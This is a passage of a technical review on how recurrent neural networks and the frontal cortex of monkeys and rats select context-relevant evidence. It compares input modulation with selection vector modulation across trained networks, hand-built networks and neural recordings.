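- If the matrices have specialised, with strengths (1, 0) and (0, 1), the dot products are −1 and 1. The first gate closes and the second opens.
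- If both matrices have strengths (½, ½), both dot products are 0, and the error doesn't move the gates at all.

Each weight matrix changes in proportion to its gate, so a closed gate protects its matrix from the new task. Separated gates therefore help the weights specialise further, and specialised weights make the gates switch faster. Early in training, both matrices relearned the current task in every block. Later, each matrix stayed with one task, and the network switched between tasks by changing the gates.

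Sandbrink and colleagues solved the dynamics of a switch for matrices that have already specialised. If c̄ is the difference between the two gates and w̄ measures specialisation, with both starting at 1, then

w̄ = √(1 − ½(τ_c/τ_w)(1 − c̄²))

where τ_c and τ_w are the time constants of the gates and weights. Specialisation is lowest halfway through the switch, when c̄ = 0. With the time constants from their main simulation, w̄ falls only to 0.994, whereas with equal time constants it would fall to 0.71. The formula assumes that the two tasks behave symmetrically, and it leaves out any learning that moves both matrices towards the current task.

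Unlike with the Hebbian rule, longer blocks helped, even when the total training time stayed the same. After learning three tasks, the network learned sums of two of them much faster than a version without fast, constrained gates. The network adapts poorly if it has too few matrices, and if it has too many, it spreads a task over several unless training also penalises large weights. Specialisation weakened gradually as the tasks became more alike.

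Sandbrink and colleagues also trained an ordinary two-layer linear network without built-in gates. Its second layer came to act as a set of gates if it learned faster than the first and its weights were penalised. In a small nonlinear test, they added the gated system to a network pretrained to recognise handwritten digits. The combined network learned to switch quickly between the normal labels and a rearranged set.

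These results show that gates need not be specified in advance, even without task labels. But the gates respond to errors, so after each task switch the network needs feedback on some wrong answers before it can answer correctly. In the two-stream task, the cue has to set the gains before the first answer, so the network must also learn a connection from the cue to the gates.

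## Changed inputs or changed dynamics: two ways a context selects evidence

In a network that has learned to set its gains from a cue, the gains scale a pulse of evidence as it enters the network and again each time the recurrent connections pass it on. Pagan and colleagues used the distinction between these two stages to write a formula that splits the effect of context into parts, which lets researchers compare networks with very different weights. The formula is based on the rule that a pulse i moves the state along a line attractor by s·i.

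### Why a pulse moves the state by s·i

Between pulses, the linearised network follows dr/dt = Mr. For a line attractor, Mρ = 0, and every other right eigenvector v₁, v₂, … has an eigenvalue with a negative real part. A pulse at time zero puts the state at i, which is a mixture of these directions:

i = e₀ρ + e₁v₁ + e₂v₂ + …

Each part changes independently of the others, so at time t the state is

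r(t) = e₀ρ + e₁exp(λ₁t)v₁ + e₂exp(λ₂t)v₂ + …

Every term except e₀ρ decays, and the state settles on the line at e₀ρ.

We can find e₀ using the selection vector s, which is a left eigenvector of M with eigenvalue zero, so sᵀM = 0. For any other eigenvector vⱼ, 0 = sᵀMvⱼ = λⱼ(s·vⱼ), and since λⱼ isn't zero, s·vⱼ = 0. The dot product of s with i therefore keeps only the ρ term, and because s·ρ = 1, s·i = e₀(s·ρ) = e₀. If ρ has length 1, e₀ is the distance the state finally moves along the line.

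Pagan and colleagues also note in their supplement that s·r stays constant between pulses, because its rate of change is sᵀMr = 0. After a pulse, the state moves along a flat surface of constant s·r until it reaches the line.

Neither the size of a pulse nor its angle to the line predicts its lasting effect. If s = (1, 1), the pulse (0.5, 0.5) moves the state by 1, while (2, −2) has no lasting effect even though it is four times as long. In three examples from the supplement, the angle between the pulse (1, 0.8) and the line varies widely, but the pulse moves the state by 0.2 along the line each time.

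### Splitting the difference between contexts

Take one stream of evidence, and let the subscripts rel and irr mark the contexts in which it is relevant and irrelevant. To solve the task, a network needs s_rel·i_rel to be larger than s_irr·i_irr. Writing Δ for the relevant value minus the irrelevant one, and a bar for the average of the two, Pagan and colleagues split the difference as follows:

Δ(s·i) = s̄·Δi + Δs·ī

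Multiplying out the right-hand side confirms this, because the cross terms s_rel·i_irr and s_irr·i_rel cancel. The term s̄·Δi is input modulation, the part due to a change in the input vector. The term Δs·ī is selection vector modulation, the part due to a change in the recurrent dynamics.

Using averages is a convention. Without them, the difference would be written as s_irr·Δi + Δs·i_irr + Δs·Δi, where the last product appears only if both vectors change. Averaging splits that product equally between the two kinds of modulation.

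Pagan and colleagues then divide the change in input into parts parallel and orthogonal to the choice axis. They assume that the direction of the line attractor, ρ, is the same in both contexts. The parallel part is (ρ·Δi)ρ. Since s·ρ = 1 in each context, it contributes ρ·Δi, which they call direct input modulation. The orthogonal part, Δi⊥, contributes s̄·Δi⊥, which they call indirect input modulation.

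Dividing each of the three contributions by their total gives shares that add up to 100%. These shares are the coordinates of a point in a triangle whose corners represent direct input modulation alone, indirect input modulation alone and selection vector modulation alone. Each stream has its own point, so a network can select location in one way and pitch in another.

The two-variable system used earlier to introduce the selection vector can produce all three corners if we add a factor a:

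dr₁/dt = a r₂ and dr₂/dt = −r₂

The line attractor is still the r₁ axis, and the selection vector is now (1, a). At time t after a pulse (p, q), the position along the line is p + aq(1 − e⁻ᵗ).

| Kind of modulation | Pulse when relevant | Pulse when irrelevant | a when relevant | a when irrelevant | Difference on choice axis at t = 0 | At t = 1 | Finally |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct input | (1, 0) | (0, 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
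| Indirect input | (0, 1) | (0, 0) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.63 | 1 |
| Selection vector | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.63 | 1 |

With direct input modulation, the two contexts differ along the choice axis as soon as the pulse arrives. With the other two kinds, the difference starts at zero and grows as the recurrent dynamics carry the pulse towards the line or away from it. In general, the immediate difference on the choice axis is ρ·Δi, the direct contribution, and the final difference is the total. In the linear approximation, the direct share is therefore the immediate difference divided by the final one. Indirect input modulation and selection vector modulation can produce identical curves, as they do here, so this measurement can't distinguish them.

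Both kinds of input modulation in the table involve early gating, which blocks irrelevant evidence before it reaches the network. Early gating can thus have a fast or a slow effect, depending on where the evidence would have entered. Input modulation can also occur without early gating. For example, with a = 1 in both contexts, a network could receive (0, 1) when the stream is relevant and (1, −1) when it is irrelevant. The final effects are 1 and 0, respectively, even though the irrelevant pulse is larger.

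The point for that last example lies outside the triangle, because its direct contribution is −1 and its indirect contribution is 2. So the triangle contains every solution with parallel line attractors only if no contribution is negative, though Pagan and colleagues describe it as containing them all.

The other two corners require s and ρ to differ. If M is symmetric in both contexts, s and ρ coincide, so a network with parallel lines can use only direct input modulation.

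The time courses also lead to a prediction about behaviour. Suppose the position on the choice axis at time T determines the choice, so that a pulse at time t has T − t to affect it. With direct input modulation, context changes the influence of early and late pulses equally. With indirect input modulation or selection vector modulation, a pulse just before the choice has almost the same influence in both contexts, and the effect of context is greater for earlier pulses.

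### Networks found by training and networks built by design

Mante and colleagues trained a network on the two-stream task, and its trajectories resembled those in their monkey recordings. Irrelevant evidence still moved the activity of both the network and the monkeys' neurons, which suggested that nothing had blocked it at the input. Mante and colleagues linearised the network and found that context acted through the selection vector, which became the leading proposal for how the brain selects evidence.

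As the technical note by Pagan and colleagues made clear, the activation form that they used makes Δi zero, so the whole difference between contexts has to appear as Δs·ī.

For the rat study, Pagan and colleagues repeated the analysis in the activity form. They used backpropagation, the standard method of computing how each weight affects the error, to train 1,000 networks from different random initial weights. They trained each network on 120,000 batches of 256 trials, and all the networks learned to do the task accurately. Most of the networks' points lay near the corner for pure selection vector modulation. Mante and colleagues' conclusion therefore held for these networks too, this time in a test that could have contradicted it.

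Pagan and colleagues next built networks for the rest of the triangle. They kept the recurrent and context weights of a trained network and replaced only the weights w through which one stream enters. Fixed points are calculated with the evidence switched off, so changing w leaves the gains, the line attractors and the selection vectors as they were. The input vector in each context is Dw, and every contribution becomes a dot product of w with a vector that the trained network already determines:

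| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Selection vector modulation | w·(D̄Δs) |
| Direct input modulation | w·(ΔDρ) |
| Indirect input modulation | w·(ΔDs̄⊥) |
| Effect of the stream when irrelevant | w·(D_irr s_irr) |

Here s̄⊥ is the part of s̄ orthogonal to the line. For example, they built a network that uses only selection vector modulation by choosing w to align as closely as possible with D̄Δs while staying orthogonal to the other three vectors. This imposes only a few conditions on 100 weights. Combining the weights for different corners gives the mixtures in between.

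The engineered networks performed the task about as well as the trained ones, wherever they lay in the triangle. They also produced similar trajectories under targeted dimensionality reduction, the method that Mante and colleagues had used to compare their network with monkeys. This method fits each neuron's activity as a weighted sum of task variables such as choice and evidence strength, uses the fitted weights to define one axis per variable, and projects activity averaged over similar trials onto these axes.

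Trajectories of this kind aren't enough to identify the mechanism, because input modulation only requires the input to change along s̄. Irrelevant evidence can remain as strong as relevant evidence in other directions, where a decoder would easily find it even though it has no effect on the choice. Mante and colleagues' network did resemble the monkeys, but networks with quite different mechanisms would have resembled them too.

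Responses to single pulses were more informative. Pagan and colleagues used regression to estimate these responses from simulated activity, and the estimates matched those they calculated directly from the networks. The difference in response between contexts had a slope over time that changed steadily with the direct share. In 30 engineered networks, this slope also predicted how the effect of context on the final choice depended on when a pulse arrived, as the theory requires.

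### Why rank one allows only input modulation

The simplest networks cannot reach part of the triangle. As shown earlier, the selection vector of a network with recurrent weights W = αβᵀ always points along β in the activity form. This fixes its direction but not its length, so showing that Δs is zero takes one more step.

The line attractor points along Dα, and the network holds a value when β·(Dα) = 1. With ρ scaled to length 1, the condition s·ρ = 1 gives s = |Dα|β. If the lines in the two contexts are parallel, then D_relα = kD_irrα for some number k. Taking the dot product of both sides with β gives k = 1, so Dα is the same vector in both contexts. The selection vector s is then also the same in both, so Δs is zero and context acts only through input modulation.

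If the lines aren't parallel, |Dα| can change, and the formula may then give some selection vector modulation even though s still points the same way. Scaling ρ to length 1 causes this, so it doesn't mean that the network has begun to accumulate a different pattern of input.

The rank-one networks that Zhang and colleagues trained also support the warning about trial-averaged trajectories. These networks can only use input modulation, and their selection vectors kept their direction. Yet Zhang and colleagues could clearly see irrelevant evidence in the networks' activity when they applied targeted dimensionality reduction.

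### What additional rank makes possible

To obtain pure selection vector modulation, Zhang and colleagues built a rank-three network by hand, with 30,000 units in three equal populations. The first population receives both streams and stores the accumulated evidence. Each stream produces its own intermediate pattern of activity across the other two populations before returning to the first population to be accumulated.

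Only the populations that carry the intermediate patterns receive a context input. One cue lowers the average gain of the second population to g, which is about 0.61 for their tanh units, and the other cue does the same to the third population. Under the first cue, the two populations therefore have gains of g and 1. For the relevant stream, their weights back to storage are proportional to −g and 1, so the combined effect is proportional to 1 − g², or about 0.63. For the irrelevant stream, the weights are proportional to 1 and −g, so the two contributions cancel (g − g = 0) and the network blocks the signal without silencing any unit.

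The cue doesn't alter the gains of the units where evidence enters, so the input vector is the same in both contexts. The selection vector changes because the cue changes the route from those units to storage. All 100 random versions of the network worked this way.

Zhang and colleagues generalised the example by describing a low-rank network as a graph. Its nodes are the input, any intermediate patterns and the accumulated decision. The strength E of each link is an average over units of three numbers multiplied together: the unit's weight in the sending pattern, its gain, and its weight in the receiving pattern. With one intermediate pattern, a pulse of size 1 eventually contributes

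E(input → decision) + E(input → intermediate) × E(intermediate → decision)

Input modulation is a change in one or both of the links that leave the input, and selection vector modulation is a change in the link from the intermediate pattern to the decision. Zhang and colleagues proved that this division agrees with that of Pagan and colleagues if the line attractor is the same in both contexts. A rank-one network has no intermediate pattern, so it cannot use selection vector modulation.

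The longer route, which passes through an intermediate pattern, is also slower. After one time constant, it has made 26% of its final contribution to the decision pattern, compared with 63% for the short route.

### Does more complex connectivity favour changed dynamics?

A graph with many intermediate patterns has many links, but only the links that start at the input can produce input modulation. Zhang and colleagues therefore predicted that networks with more complex connectivity would rely more on selection vector modulation.

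To test this, they trained 100 networks of 128 units, with no restriction on rank, at each of 20 strengths of a penalty on large weights. They measured complexity by effective dimension, the sum of the squared singular values of the weight matrix divided by the square of the largest. Singular values of 1, 0.8 and 0.7 give an effective dimension of 2.13, while 1, 0.1 and 0.01 give 1.01, although both matrices have rank three. Stronger penalties produced networks with lower effective dimension.

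The rank correlation between effective dimension and the share of selection vector modulation was 0.92 over 3,892 measurements. (There were only 2,000 networks, so the measurements presumably include each of the two streams separately.) The correlation suggests why the networks trained by Pagan and colleagues gathered in one corner. The team describes no penalty on large weights, and training without one tends to leave a network with many patterns of connectivity. The cluster may therefore reflect the choice of training method as much as the demands of the task.

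The proportions are less certain for the networks with the weakest penalties. Zhang and colleagues report in their published reply to reviewers that these networks' line attractors pointed in noticeably different directions in the two contexts. The formula assumes the lines are parallel, so some of the measured selection vector modulation may come from rotation of the line.

Zhang and colleagues also looked for signs of selection vector modulation that an experimenter could detect without knowing the weights. In networks of low effective dimension, a unit's response to a pulse either decayed like the input or rose and stayed high like the decision. Networks of high effective dimension also had units whose responses rose and then fell, as expected of an intermediate pattern. Zhang and colleagues summarised each network by decomposing its pulse responses into one persistent pattern and several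 transient ones. The share of transient variance outside the largest transient pattern had a rank correlation of 0.90 with the share of selection vector modulation.

One reviewer doubted that this index would work on brain recordings, because neurons also carry signals unrelated to the task. Zhang and colleagues tested this by adding a second population, which was active but did not affect the output, to each of 75 trained networks, and the correlation disappeared. They then searched the original networks for activity they could remove without changing the response to a pulse and found little, which explains why the index had worked there. They therefore toned down their claims about experiments. The same reviewer pointed out that the rank-one proof was already in Pagan and colleagues' work, and Zhang and colleagues agreed.

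### Where other published models lie

Several other groups have explained the two-stream task with networks that seem to contradict Mante and colleagues' account. In their supplement, Pagan and colleagues place three of these models in the triangle.

*The role of population structure in computations through neural dynamics* (Dubreuil, Valente and colleagues, 2022) found that rank-one networks can solve the task if their units come from at least two populations with different patterns of connection. The context lowers the gain of the units that respond mainly to the irrelevant stream. These networks lie on the boundary between direct and indirect input modulation. Valente and colleagues also showed that rank-one networks can closely mimic the activity of networks with unrestricted rank. Pagan and colleagues reject the apparent implication that both select evidence in the same way, because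 their own trained networks mostly use selection vector modulation, which no rank-one network with parallel lines can do. Their argument depends on a technical note co-written by two of Dubreuil's co-authors, Adrian Valente and Srdjan Ostojic.

In *Latent circuit inference from heterogeneous neural responses during cognitive tasks*, Langdon and Engel (2025) fitted an eight-node circuit to the activity of a trained 50-unit network. Two nodes represent the contexts, four the possible kinds of evidence, and two the choices. The fitted circuit explained 96% of the variance in activity on held-out trials. Each context node inhibits the nodes for evidence that is irrelevant in that context, which prevents them from driving the choice.

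Pagan and colleagues place an idealised version of this circuit at the corner for indirect input modulation. Inhibition lowers the gain of the nodes that carry the irrelevant evidence, so an incoming pulse produces less activity in them. These nodes aren't part of the choice axis, and their connections to the choice nodes stay the same, so the selection vector doesn't change.

The disagreement is over whether the small circuit reveals how the large network works. Pagan and colleagues object that each node had to correspond to one task variable, and that it isn't clear whether a less restricted circuit would give the same result. Langdon and Engel translated changes in the small circuit's connections into changes in the large network's weights, and the large network's behaviour changed as predicted. This intervention is stronger support than a good fit, since a model can reproduce a network's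 activity without sharing its mechanism. But the evidence comes from a network of 40 excitatory and 10 inhibitory units, and Pagan and colleagues' tanh networks may have learned a different solution.

Flesch, Juechems and colleagues (2022), in *Orthogonal representations for robust context-dependent task performance in brains and neural networks*, mainly studied feedforward networks but also described a recurrent version. It has four accumulators, one for each direction of evidence in each stream. Each is a rectifier that feeds back to itself with weight 1, and the context input switches off the two accumulators for the irrelevant stream. Switching off an accumulator reduces its response to both incoming evidence and its own feedback, so Pagan and colleagues classify the model as half direct input modulation and half selection vector modulation.

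The even split comes from the convention of using averages. When a stream is irrelevant, its input vector is zero, and the selection vector for that context gives no weight to the units the stream would have reached. Changing only one of these vectors would therefore have no effect. The whole effect is the product Δs·Δi, which the formula divides equally.

This model also lacks parallel line attractors, because different units store the evidence in each context. For such cases, Pagan and colleagues split selection vector modulation into two terms. They write each selection vector as ρ plus a part orthogonal to ρ, so that Δs·ī becomes Δs⊥·ī + Δρ·ī. The second term measures rotation of the line attractor, and the added term turns the triangle into a tetrahedron. Under this extended formula, the half that they attribute to selection vector modulation in Flesch and colleagues' model comes entirely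 from rotation of the line attractor.

Rotation can also make the two contexts differ immediately even when the input stays the same, because the same pulse projects differently onto the two lines. A fast difference therefore implies direct input modulation only if the lines are parallel.

The extra term can also be misleading. In the two-unit accumulator used earlier to compare the two linear forms, the gains rotate the line but leave the selection vector unchanged. The extended formula gives contributions of 0.75 from direct input modulation, 0.67 from rotation and −0.67 from the change in s⊥. The last two cancel exactly and do not reflect any change in what the network accumulates.

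### A difference in mechanism or in coordinates?

As shown earlier, the two linear forms divide the same total effect differently. If s is the selection vector in the activity form, the corresponding vector in the activation form is Ds, and the effect of context on a stream with input weights w is w·Δ(Ds). In activations this is all selection vector modulation. In activities it has two parts:

Δ(Ds) = ΔDs̄ + D̄Δs

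This is the product rule for a quantity with two factors. The factor D is the gain applied to a pulse when it first passes through the units. The selection vector also depends on the gains, but only those applied on later passes through the recurrent connections. In the activity form, input modulation is therefore the part of the effect due to first-pass gains, and selection vector modulation is the part due to gains on all later passes. The distinction describes a real property of the network, provided the analyst says which form it refers to.

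Replacing the activities with fixed mixtures of them, the same in both contexts, doesn't change the shares of input modulation and selection vector modulation. It can change the split between direct and indirect input modulation, because that split depends on which directions are at right angles. Suppose the choice axis points along (1, 1) and the input changes along (1, −1), which is purely indirect. Doubling the scale of the second neuron turns these directions into (1, 2) and (1, −2), which are not at right angles, so part of the same change now counts as direct. Rescaling each neuron's firing rate before the analysis can therefore move a network up or down the triangle.

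The result also depends on where we say the network begins. Suppose unit A receives the evidence and passes it to unit B, which passes it to an accumulator C, and context changes only the gain of B.

- If the analysis includes all three units, the pulse enters at A in the same way in both contexts, and what changes is its route to C. This is selection vector modulation.
- If the analysis includes only B and C, the output of A is the input. Context changes how strongly B responds to it, which is indirect input modulation.
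- If the analysis includes only C, context changes the input that C receives, which is direct input modulation.

The three units do the same thing in each case, so a claim that the brain uses one mechanism or the other has to specify a set of neurons. Input modulation also need not happen in an earlier brain area. In Dubreuil and colleagues' networks, it happens among the same units that accumulate the evidence.

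Timing can't settle whether a context changes the inputs or the dynamics. Pagan and colleagues warn that recurrent dynamics faster than their measurements would look like a change in input. The chain of three units shows that a change in input can also look like a change in dynamics. The difference between contexts at C grows gradually when measured from the pulse's arrival at A, even though an analysis of C alone would classify it as direct.

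Even when the form, scaling and boundary are fixed, activity may not be enough to identify the mechanism. Soldado-Magraner and colleagues found that models with changed inputs and models with changed dynamics fitted monkey recordings equally well. Zhang and colleagues constructed two networks in which every unit always has exactly the same activity as its counterpart. Both networks form two intermediate copies of one stream, one present in both contexts and the other only when the stream is relevant. The first network accumulates the copy that context has already gated. The second accumulates the copy that is always present, but through connections whose effect cancels when the stream is irrelevant.

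The first network uses input modulation for this stream and the second uses selection vector modulation, as Zhang and colleagues define these terms. No recording of normal activity could distinguish the two networks, but removing the gated copy could. It would stop the first network from accumulating the stream and leave the second network's decisions unchanged.

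## What recordings from monkeys and rats show

An analyst can calculate every gain in a trained network from the weights and the operating point. But in an animal, the weights and the neurons' input-output curves are unknown, and electrodes record only a small share of the neurons involved. Researchers therefore record activity while the animal performs the task, assume that a linear system produced the activity in each context, and search for the matrices that best reproduce it.

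When a linear model is derived from a network, the analyst knows both factors of its recurrent matrix, DW. Fitting a model to recordings gives only a single matrix, usually for a few summary dimensions of the activity, so the analyst can't trace a difference between contexts to the gains of particular neurons. A good fit shows that this linear system could have produced the activity, but others might have produced it equally well.

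### Irrelevant evidence reaches frontal cortex

Mante and colleagues trained two macaques, A and F, on the task with moving coloured dots. The shape and colour of the fixation point indicated whether the monkey should judge motion or colour. The dots appeared for 750 milliseconds, and after a delay the monkey looked at one of two targets. Motion and colour each had three strengths in each direction, which makes 36 combinations per context.

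The recordings came from in and around the frontal eye field, a part of prefrontal cortex that helps select and execute eye movements. They covered 388 single neurons and 1,014 multi-unit signals, each of which mixes the spikes of several neurons. Most units were recorded in separate sessions, so Mante and colleagues averaged each unit's activity over similar trials and analysed the averages as if they belonged to one population.

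The recordings did not fit a common theory of attention, in which the brain filters out irrelevant evidence in sensory areas before it reaches the circuit that makes the decision. Irrelevant evidence produced a somewhat weaker response than relevant evidence, but the reduction was too small to explain the monkeys' choices. Strong irrelevant motion moved the activity further along the motion axis than relevant motion of medium strength did, yet it had almost no effect on the monkey's choice.

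Motion evidence also pushed the activity in a direction that overlapped little with the choice axis. The activity moved in an arc along the choice axis and had returned close to it by the time the dots disappeared. The axes for motion, colour and choice had nearly the same directions in both contexts, but the activity as a whole occupied a different region in each, as it would if the cue moved the operating point.

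Mante and colleagues also rejected two models in which either the input axis or the choice axis turns so that the two line up only when the evidence is relevant. Their argument rules out mechanisms in which the overlap between these axes determines the effect of the evidence. However, the axes don't reveal the selection vector, so a modest change in the input could still select the relevant evidence.

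The results for colour in monkey F were less clear. The response to colour closely resembled the response to a choice, as early filtering would predict, but a weak colour signal remained in both contexts. Mante and colleagues could neither accept nor reject early filtering in this case.

### Fitting a linear system to each context

Soldado-Magraner and colleagues returned to these recordings and fitted linear models to 727 units from monkey A and 574 from monkey F. Their model describes the population by a short list of numbers x, called the latent state:

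x(t) = A x(t−1) + B_mot u_mot(t) + B_col u_col(t)

y(t) = C x(t) + d

Each step lasts 50 milliseconds. The matrix A describes the recurrent dynamics, and the two B matrices set the directions in which motion and colour push the state. C and d convert the state into the activities y of all the units. The fitting procedure also inferred the inputs u, because nobody had recorded the signals reaching this part of the brain.

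With both the inputs and the dynamics unknown, a model could reproduce any activity by putting all of it into the inputs. Soldado-Magraner and colleagues prevented this in several ways. They penalised large inputs, used the same input signals in both contexts, and gave all strengths of evidence in one direction the same time course, scaled up or down. Only the following could differ between contexts:

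- the starting state alone
- the starting state and the input matrices B
- the starting state and the dynamics matrix A
- the starting state, A and B

To test the models, they left out one of the 36 combinations at a time, fitted each model to the rest, and predicted the missing activity. This was possible because each strength of motion and each strength of colour also appeared in other combinations. The first model did much worse than the other three, as expected, because a different starting state in a linear system shifts the activity by the same amount whatever the evidence. The other three performed about equally well, and allowing both A and B to change brought no improvement over changing just one.

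The best models explained 27% of the variance. This figure is probably low in part because the data were unsmoothed and included units that fired less than once per second. To test whether the assumption of linear dynamics also lowered it, Soldado-Magraner and colleagues built a more flexible model, tensor factor regression, in which an input at one moment can have any effect on the activity at any other moment. The linear system is a special case of this model. The more flexible model fit the data little or no better, which is good evidence that linear dynamics describe the averaged activity within a context about as well as a much less restricted model.

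Tensor factor regression still adds together the effects of the separate inputs, however, so the comparison can't show whether motion and colour interact within a context. The inferred inputs also weren't proportional to the evidence. For both motion and colour, one part of the input varied with the signed strength of the evidence, and another varied with its strength regardless of direction. "Linear" here therefore describes how the circuit processes its inputs, and those inputs may depend nonlinearly on the dots.

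### Two explanations for the same activity

The model with changed inputs and the model with changed dynamics select evidence in quite different ways. Soldado-Magraner and colleagues fitted each of them 100 times from random starting values. The averages for monkey A were:

| | Changed inputs | Changed dynamics |
|---|---|---|
| Dimensions of the latent state | 18 | 16 |
| Irrelevant input compared with relevant | Weaker by 38% (motion) and 22% (colour) | The same |
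| Change in input direction between contexts | 33° (motion), 25° (colour) | None |
| Largest eigenvalue | 0.98 | 0.96 (motion context), 0.99 (colour context) |
| Share of patterns with time constants above 224 ms | 55% | 35% (motion context), 41% (colour context) |
| Response to a brief push in a random direction | Decays | Grows, then decays |

In the model with changed inputs, weakening the irrelevant motion by 38% would alone leave 62% of its effect. The change in the input's direction must therefore account for much of the reduction in that effect, by turning the input away from the patterns that the dynamics preserve. A 38% weakening is within the range of some attention effects measured in sensory areas. The model also reproduced the trajectories that Mante and colleagues had found, including the apparently stable response to irrelevant evidence.

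The model with changed dynamics depends on transient amplification, in which activity grows for a while even though every pattern in the system decays. This can happen when the right eigenvectors are not at right angles to one another. Take a system with two variables:

x₁(t+1) = 0.9x₁(t) + x₂(t) and x₂(t+1) = 0.5x₂(t)

Its eigenvalues are 0.9 and 0.5, so all activity eventually decays. But a push of (0, 1) becomes (1, 0.5) after one step, (1.4, 0.25) after two and (1.51, 0.125) after three. The length of the state grows from 1 to about 1.5 over these steps, then starts to shrink. In the fitted model, dynamics of this kind make relevant evidence persist for some time, whereas irrelevant evidence decays quickly.

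Soldado-Magraner and colleagues checked their method on a trained network whose mechanism they knew. They described the network in activations, where context cannot change the input vector, so the model in which context changes the inputs had to be wrong. It still fitted the network's responses as well as the correct model, but it needed a very large number of dimensions and extreme amplification, which suggested that it was reproducing the effects of a different mechanism. The fits to the monkeys' activity needed neither, so this check doesn't favour either explanation of that activity.

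Both models also differ from a simple line attractor. Each has one pattern that lasts longer than the trial, and irrelevant evidence hardly enters it, as the theory requires. But relevant evidence enters most strongly into patterns with time constants of only 140 to 224 milliseconds. Choice-related activity first appears in these faster, rotating patterns and later moves to slower ones that hardly rotate. The direction of this later activity lies within 18 degrees, on average, of the choice axis that Mante and colleagues had found.

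Aoi, Mante and Pillow (2020), in *Prefrontal cortex exhibits multidimensional dynamic encoding during decision-making*, also found two phases, but with the rotation in the second, after a period of straight accumulation. Soldado-Magraner and colleagues instead found most of the rotation in the early phase in their fits. When they applied the same fitting method to the trained network, they found no second phase, so trained networks may be too simple a model of this part of the brain.

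The data from monkey F partly confirmed these findings. Its motion results led to similar mechanisms, but its colour signal was weak or absent, its neurons integrated motion strongly in both contexts, and the two phases were less distinct. The analysis also used only correct trials from both animals. On those trials the relevant evidence always points towards the chosen target, so it is hard to separate the effect of the evidence from activity that accompanies the choice for other reasons.

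Briefly perturbing the neural activity might show which model is right, whereas more recordings of the same kind would not. Soldado-Magraner and colleagues simulated such perturbations along the directions in which the recorded activity varied most. In models whose dynamics changed between contexts, perturbations along several of these directions grew before they faded, while in models whose inputs changed, they consistently decayed. Models that changed both gave intermediate results. A gain-modulated network written in terms of activities will usually be of this third kind, because its gains affect both the input and the recurrent matrix. Briefly removing the motion or colour signal from the dots would be easier than perturbing neurons, but in simulations it produced only subtle differences between the models.

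### Rats and precisely timed evidence

Pagan and colleagues gave rats evidence in pulses, rather than in a continuous stream as with the dots. On each trial, the rat heard very short tones for 1.3 seconds, averaging 40 per second. Each tone came from the left or the right and was either low (6.5 kHz) or high (14 kHz). In the location context, the rat had to turn towards the side with more tones. In the pitch context, it had to turn right if more tones were high and left if more were low. The context stayed the same for blocks of at least 30 trials, and a cue before each trial indicated which one applied.

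Most rats learned the task in two to five months, and trained rats switched rules within four trials of a new block. Pagan and colleagues recorded 3,495 neurons from seven rats over 199 sessions. Five rats provided 3,285 neurons from the frontal orienting fields, and the other two provided 210 from the medial prefrontal cortex. One sentence in the paper's methods attributes all 3,495 to the frontal orienting fields, but the counts for individual rats add up to 3,285 for that region. The frontal orienting fields may correspond to the monkeys' frontal eye field. Silencing them on both sides of the brain impaired performance in the three rats tested.

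As in the monkeys, irrelevant evidence remained visible in the population's activity. Choice-related activity moved along a nearly straight line while the tones played. Pagan and colleagues estimated this choice axis separately for each context and found that the two axes differed by an average of 1.6 degrees. In six of the seven rats, the angle was no larger than expected by chance. This supports their theory's assumption of parallel line attractors, although a straight choice axis doesn't prove that the brain has a line attractor.

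Because they knew exactly when each tone had played, they could estimate the average effect of a single pulse, even though many pulses overlapped. They described each neuron's activity in 20-millisecond bins as a sum:

activity = choice effect + context effect + time effect + responses to all recent pulses

Pagan and colleagues used regression to estimate separate pulse responses for location and pitch in each context, up to 0.65 seconds after the pulse. They included both correct and incorrect trials, so they could distinguish responses to evidence from activity that predicted the choice. They then projected the responses onto the choice axis and, for each feature, subtracted the response in the context where it was irrelevant from the response in the context where it was relevant.

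In some cases this difference was almost constant from the moment of the pulse, and in others it grew gradually. The slope of a line fitted to the difference summarises this. A flat line indicates that context acts mostly through direct input modulation, and a rising line indicates one or both of the slower mechanisms. The slope varied widely from rat to rat, and a rat's slope for location did not predict its slope for pitch. Animals that performed the task similarly well therefore seemed to select evidence in different ways, and a single animal could select location and pitch evidence differently.

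### Linking the neurons to the choices

Estimates from noisy recordings can vary because of noise alone, especially with few neurons, and three of the seven rats had fewer than 100 recorded neurons each. Pagan and colleagues therefore tested whether the neural variation predicted behaviour.

They used a second regression to estimate how strongly pulses at different times influenced a rat's choices. For each stream, they again subtracted the influence in the irrelevant context from the influence in the relevant one. If the rat's choice depends on the position along the choice axis when the tones end, this behavioural difference should be a mirror image of the neural one. This is because, under the slower mechanisms, the last pulses have little time to produce a difference.

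The behavioural difference should therefore fall steeply when the neural difference rises steeply. With one value per stream for each of the seven rats, the correlation between the two slopes was −0.73 (p < 0.01). Pagan and colleagues estimated the neural slopes from pulses in the first half of the trial and the behavioural slopes from pulses in the second half, so random fluctuations in the same pulses could not have created the correlation.

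This result supports the idea that activity along the choice axis reflects the process behind the choice, and that the measured differences between rats are real. If choice-related activity in these regions merely accompanied a decision made elsewhere, its response to pulses might not have matched the timing of the behaviour. A general difference between rats, such as in alertness, is an unlikely explanation for the result, because it should have made the slopes for location and pitch similar within each rat.

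The sample is small, with 14 pairs of values from only seven animals. A correlation of −0.73 means that one slope accounts for about 53% of the variance in the other. For location alone and for pitch alone, the correlation was −0.71, with p-values between 0.05 and 0.1.

The correlation also can't distinguish between the two slower mechanisms, indirect input modulation and selection vector modulation, because it concerns only how quickly context takes effect. Distinguishing them would require knowing the selection vector in each context, which Pagan and colleagues could not estimate from these recordings. The predicted mirror image requires only that choices follow the choice axis and that pulses have similar effects throughout the trial, so it would appear whether changes in gain or some other process caused the difference between contexts.

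### Experiments that intervene

Some context effects arise before the evidence reaches frontal cortex. McGaughey and Gold (2026), in *Sensory adaptation and pupil-linked arousal support flexible evidence accumulation*, recorded from the middle temporal area, which processes visual motion, while monkeys judged moving dots. They link flexible accumulation partly to adaptation, the change in a neuron's response after exposure to a stimulus. The context here was the recent history of the motion, so the result doesn't show that a cue can filter out one of two streams in the same way.

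In *Selective filtering of relevant sensory signals in parietal cortex*, Bassi, Saxena and colleagues (2026) tested filtering by adding an artificial signal to the brain. Mice ran through a virtual maze and turned left or right depending on where a sound came from. On a third of trials, a 100-millisecond flash of light activated nerve fibres that run from auditory cortex to parietal cortex. The flash carried no information about the correct turn. The mice later received the same sounds and flashes with no task to perform.

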